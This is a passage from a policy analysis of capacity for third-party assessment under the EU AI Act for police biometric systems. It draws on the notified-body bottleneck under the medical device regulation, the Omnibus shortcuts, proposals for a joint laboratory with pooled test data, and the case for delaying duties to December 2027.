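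About 20 bodies were due to apply for designation on 26 November 2017, the first possible day. The Commission had published the codes they needed only the day before, according to Citeline's *EU Commission Issues A Last-Minute Implementing Regulation For Notified Bodies*. The number of designated bodies then grew slowly. The Commission later predicted 43 for medical devices and 12 for laboratory diagnostics, which have their own regulation, according to Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR*. Laura de Vries, a Dutch health inspector, said in RAPS's *Euro Convergence* that designation was a much heavier process than under the old directives and that qualified experts were very hard to find.

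By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. Issuing a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Many certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, so patients could have lost access to devices that worked well. Parliament and Council therefore gave manufacturers of higher-risk devices until the end of 2027 to comply, and most others until the end of 2028, if they met certain conditions. They had already postponed the regulation's start by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic.

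RAPS reports that at a conference in 2026, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt linked the continuing bottleneck to the backlog from the change of law. In May 2026, the Commission adopted common procedural rules for medical notified bodies, nine years after the regulation itself. It wanted to end divergent interpretations and make the process more predictable, according to Crawford and Loh (2026) in *Europe Legislates More Formal Processes and Timelines Related to Notified Bodies*. The industry group MedTech Europe had asked for predictable timelines and fees. RAPS quotes it as calling them essential for investment, particularly by smaller companies.

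The comparison with medical devices is limited because police biometrics may involve only a few dozen products, and medical notified bodies had to deal with thousands. Police can also usually investigate without a new face-search product, but hospitals cannot do without many medical devices. If a queue formed for police software, it would therefore do less harm, and legislators would have less reason to extend the deadline.

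The medical experience is more useful as a guide to timing. As of early December 2026, the high-risk duties are due to apply in a year, on 2 December 2027. If certification takes 13 to 18 months, as it has in the medical sector, a vendor that wants a certificate by then should already have applied. Face search needs no clinical evidence, so its assessment could be faster, but an authority doing its first assessment will probably be slow.

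The two fields may also compete for staff. Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, has warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members would benefit from easier designation, but their experience since 2017 makes the warning credible.

### What the Omnibus shortcuts do

The Omnibus contains three measures to get more notified bodies working sooner. All of them start from bodies that already assess other products.

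| Measure | Who benefits | Effect on police face search |
|---|---|---|
| Single application | Bodies that seek designation under the AI Act and a product law listed in Section A of Annex I | None |
| Reuse of existing documents and certificates | Bodies already designated under another EU product law | At most indirect |
| Temporary power to assess AI | Bodies already notified under those Section A product laws | None for stand-alone software |

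A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once for AI, and the new designation covers all of them. The European Parliament and Council give the medical device regulations as an example. The single application could save a medical assessor months of duplicate paperwork. It doesn't help a data protection authority, which assesses police systems without applying for designation.

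Under the amended Article 29(4), which the European Union published in July 2026, a body can use its existing designation documents to speed up its application to assess AI systems. This could help a certifier of radio equipment qualify to assess face search for stadiums, because its documents may already show that it is independent and well organised, though they will not show that its staff understand face recognition. Police systems would benefit only if the same firm built a good biometrics laboratory and the public authority hired it.

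According to the recitals, the temporary power to assess AI before designation lasts 18 months from the Omnibus's entry into force. It would then end six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin in August 2028. However, Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for the application, 28 January 2028, so a body that applies on time may be able to continue while it waits for a decision. The Commission should clarify whether it can.

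The wireless face scanner may be an exception. If an authority has already checked a radio assessor's AI expertise, that assessor could use the temporary power to assess the scanner, even if it is for a police force.

The Omnibus also increases demand for assessors, because the AI Office will use the same few notified bodies for its own assessments.

These measures address detailed complaints from manufacturers and their assessors. Testing police biometrics requires funding for public authorities, access to laboratories and lawful test data, and the Omnibus provides none of these. It requires adequate resources for the AI Office but does not strengthen member states' existing duty to fund their own authorities.

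### Sharing people, laboratories and data

A joint European laboratory would suit the numbers well. Twenty or thirty specialists in one place could cover every skill needed, keep one secure database and gain experience with each product they test. The testing support structures in Article 84 offer a legal basis. The national authority would still decide on the certificate.

If 27 countries relied on one laboratory, a mistake in its method would affect all of them, and a queue there would delay them all. Some police forces would refuse to send images abroad. De Vries opposed centralising medical approvals because she doubted that one organisation could attract the experts and keep their expertise. That argument is weaker for police biometrics, where the alternative is often a national authority with no biometrics expert. The laboratory could also employ people who live in different countries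 and travel to police premises when the images cannot leave the building.

The TÜV-Verband has proposed a broader body, an EU product safety agency, to make countries apply product rules in the same way. This might help, but the agency would take years to create and would have no particular knowledge of policing.

Pooled test data may be the best value of all. If each of the 27 member states recruited 400 volunteers, the pooled set would cover 10,800 people, compared with 401 in the British tests. That is enough to check a false positive rate of 0.1% separately for three population groups, if each person counts as one trial and the software makes no mistakes. No country would have to recruit more people than the British did. The main danger is a leak, which would spoil the tests in every country, so the laboratory should hold the images itself.

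Countries could also specialise, with one authority learning to test face recognition, another voice recognition and a third emotion recognition. This would need no new institution and would give each team regular work. But Article 43(1) does not clearly let the authority in a police force's own country hand the whole assessment to a foreign one. It would be safer for the specialist authority to do the measurements and the home authority to check them and sign the certificate. Large countries may not want to depend on a small neighbour, and the neighbour may not want to pay for other countries' tests, so they should agree on fees in advance.

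An authority can already call on the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts for occasional advice. The Omnibus links the fees that member states may have to pay to the rate the Commission pays. A few days of a panel member's time could help an authority review a test plan but could not replace a laboratory.

Assessors may also save time by using AI to compare documents and look for gaps in a technical file. This can shorten the 30 days of reading, but not the time needed to recruit volunteers or obtain a security clearance. Speakers at the 2026 medical conference stressed that whoever uses such a tool remains responsible for its accuracy.

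A joint laboratory with pooled data should come first, because it deals with the shortages that small countries are least able to solve alone. These countries would still need their own staff to read the laboratory's report critically, but their teams would be smaller.

### Was the delay to December 2027 justified?

The legislators had good reasons to postpone the duties for security systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. Many authorities also did not exist yet. If the duties had begun on time, vendors of biometric systems would have needed certificates that few authorities could issue, and some products would have stayed off the market for reasons unrelated to their quality. Overloaded assessors might also have approved systems they had barely tested,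 which would have been worse because police and judges could have trusted the certificates.

The argument for delay is much weaker for re-offending scores and visa-risk tools. Providers assess these tools themselves, so they never needed a notified body. Late standards make self-assessment harder, but a provider can define its own metrics and document its reasons. The legislators could have kept the earlier date for these tools, or at least brought forward the duties to keep records and test for bias. They chose one date for everything in Annex III, so the shortage of assessors for biometrics became part of the case for delaying all providers' duties, including those of providers that don't need an outside assessor.

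The delay will also let more unassessed designs reach the market, putting people at risk of being wrongly identified or scored. Each postponement makes the next deadline less credible, and a government that expects another extension has little reason to pay for specialists now.

For biometrics, a delay was probably better than issuing certificates without proper tests, but it helps only if the authorities use the time to prepare. To be ready, an authority should have its budget approved and its first specialists in place by early 2027, then spend that summer on a trial assessment of a product that its police already use. The trial would show how long the work takes and which skills are missing, while there is still time to hire a laboratory.
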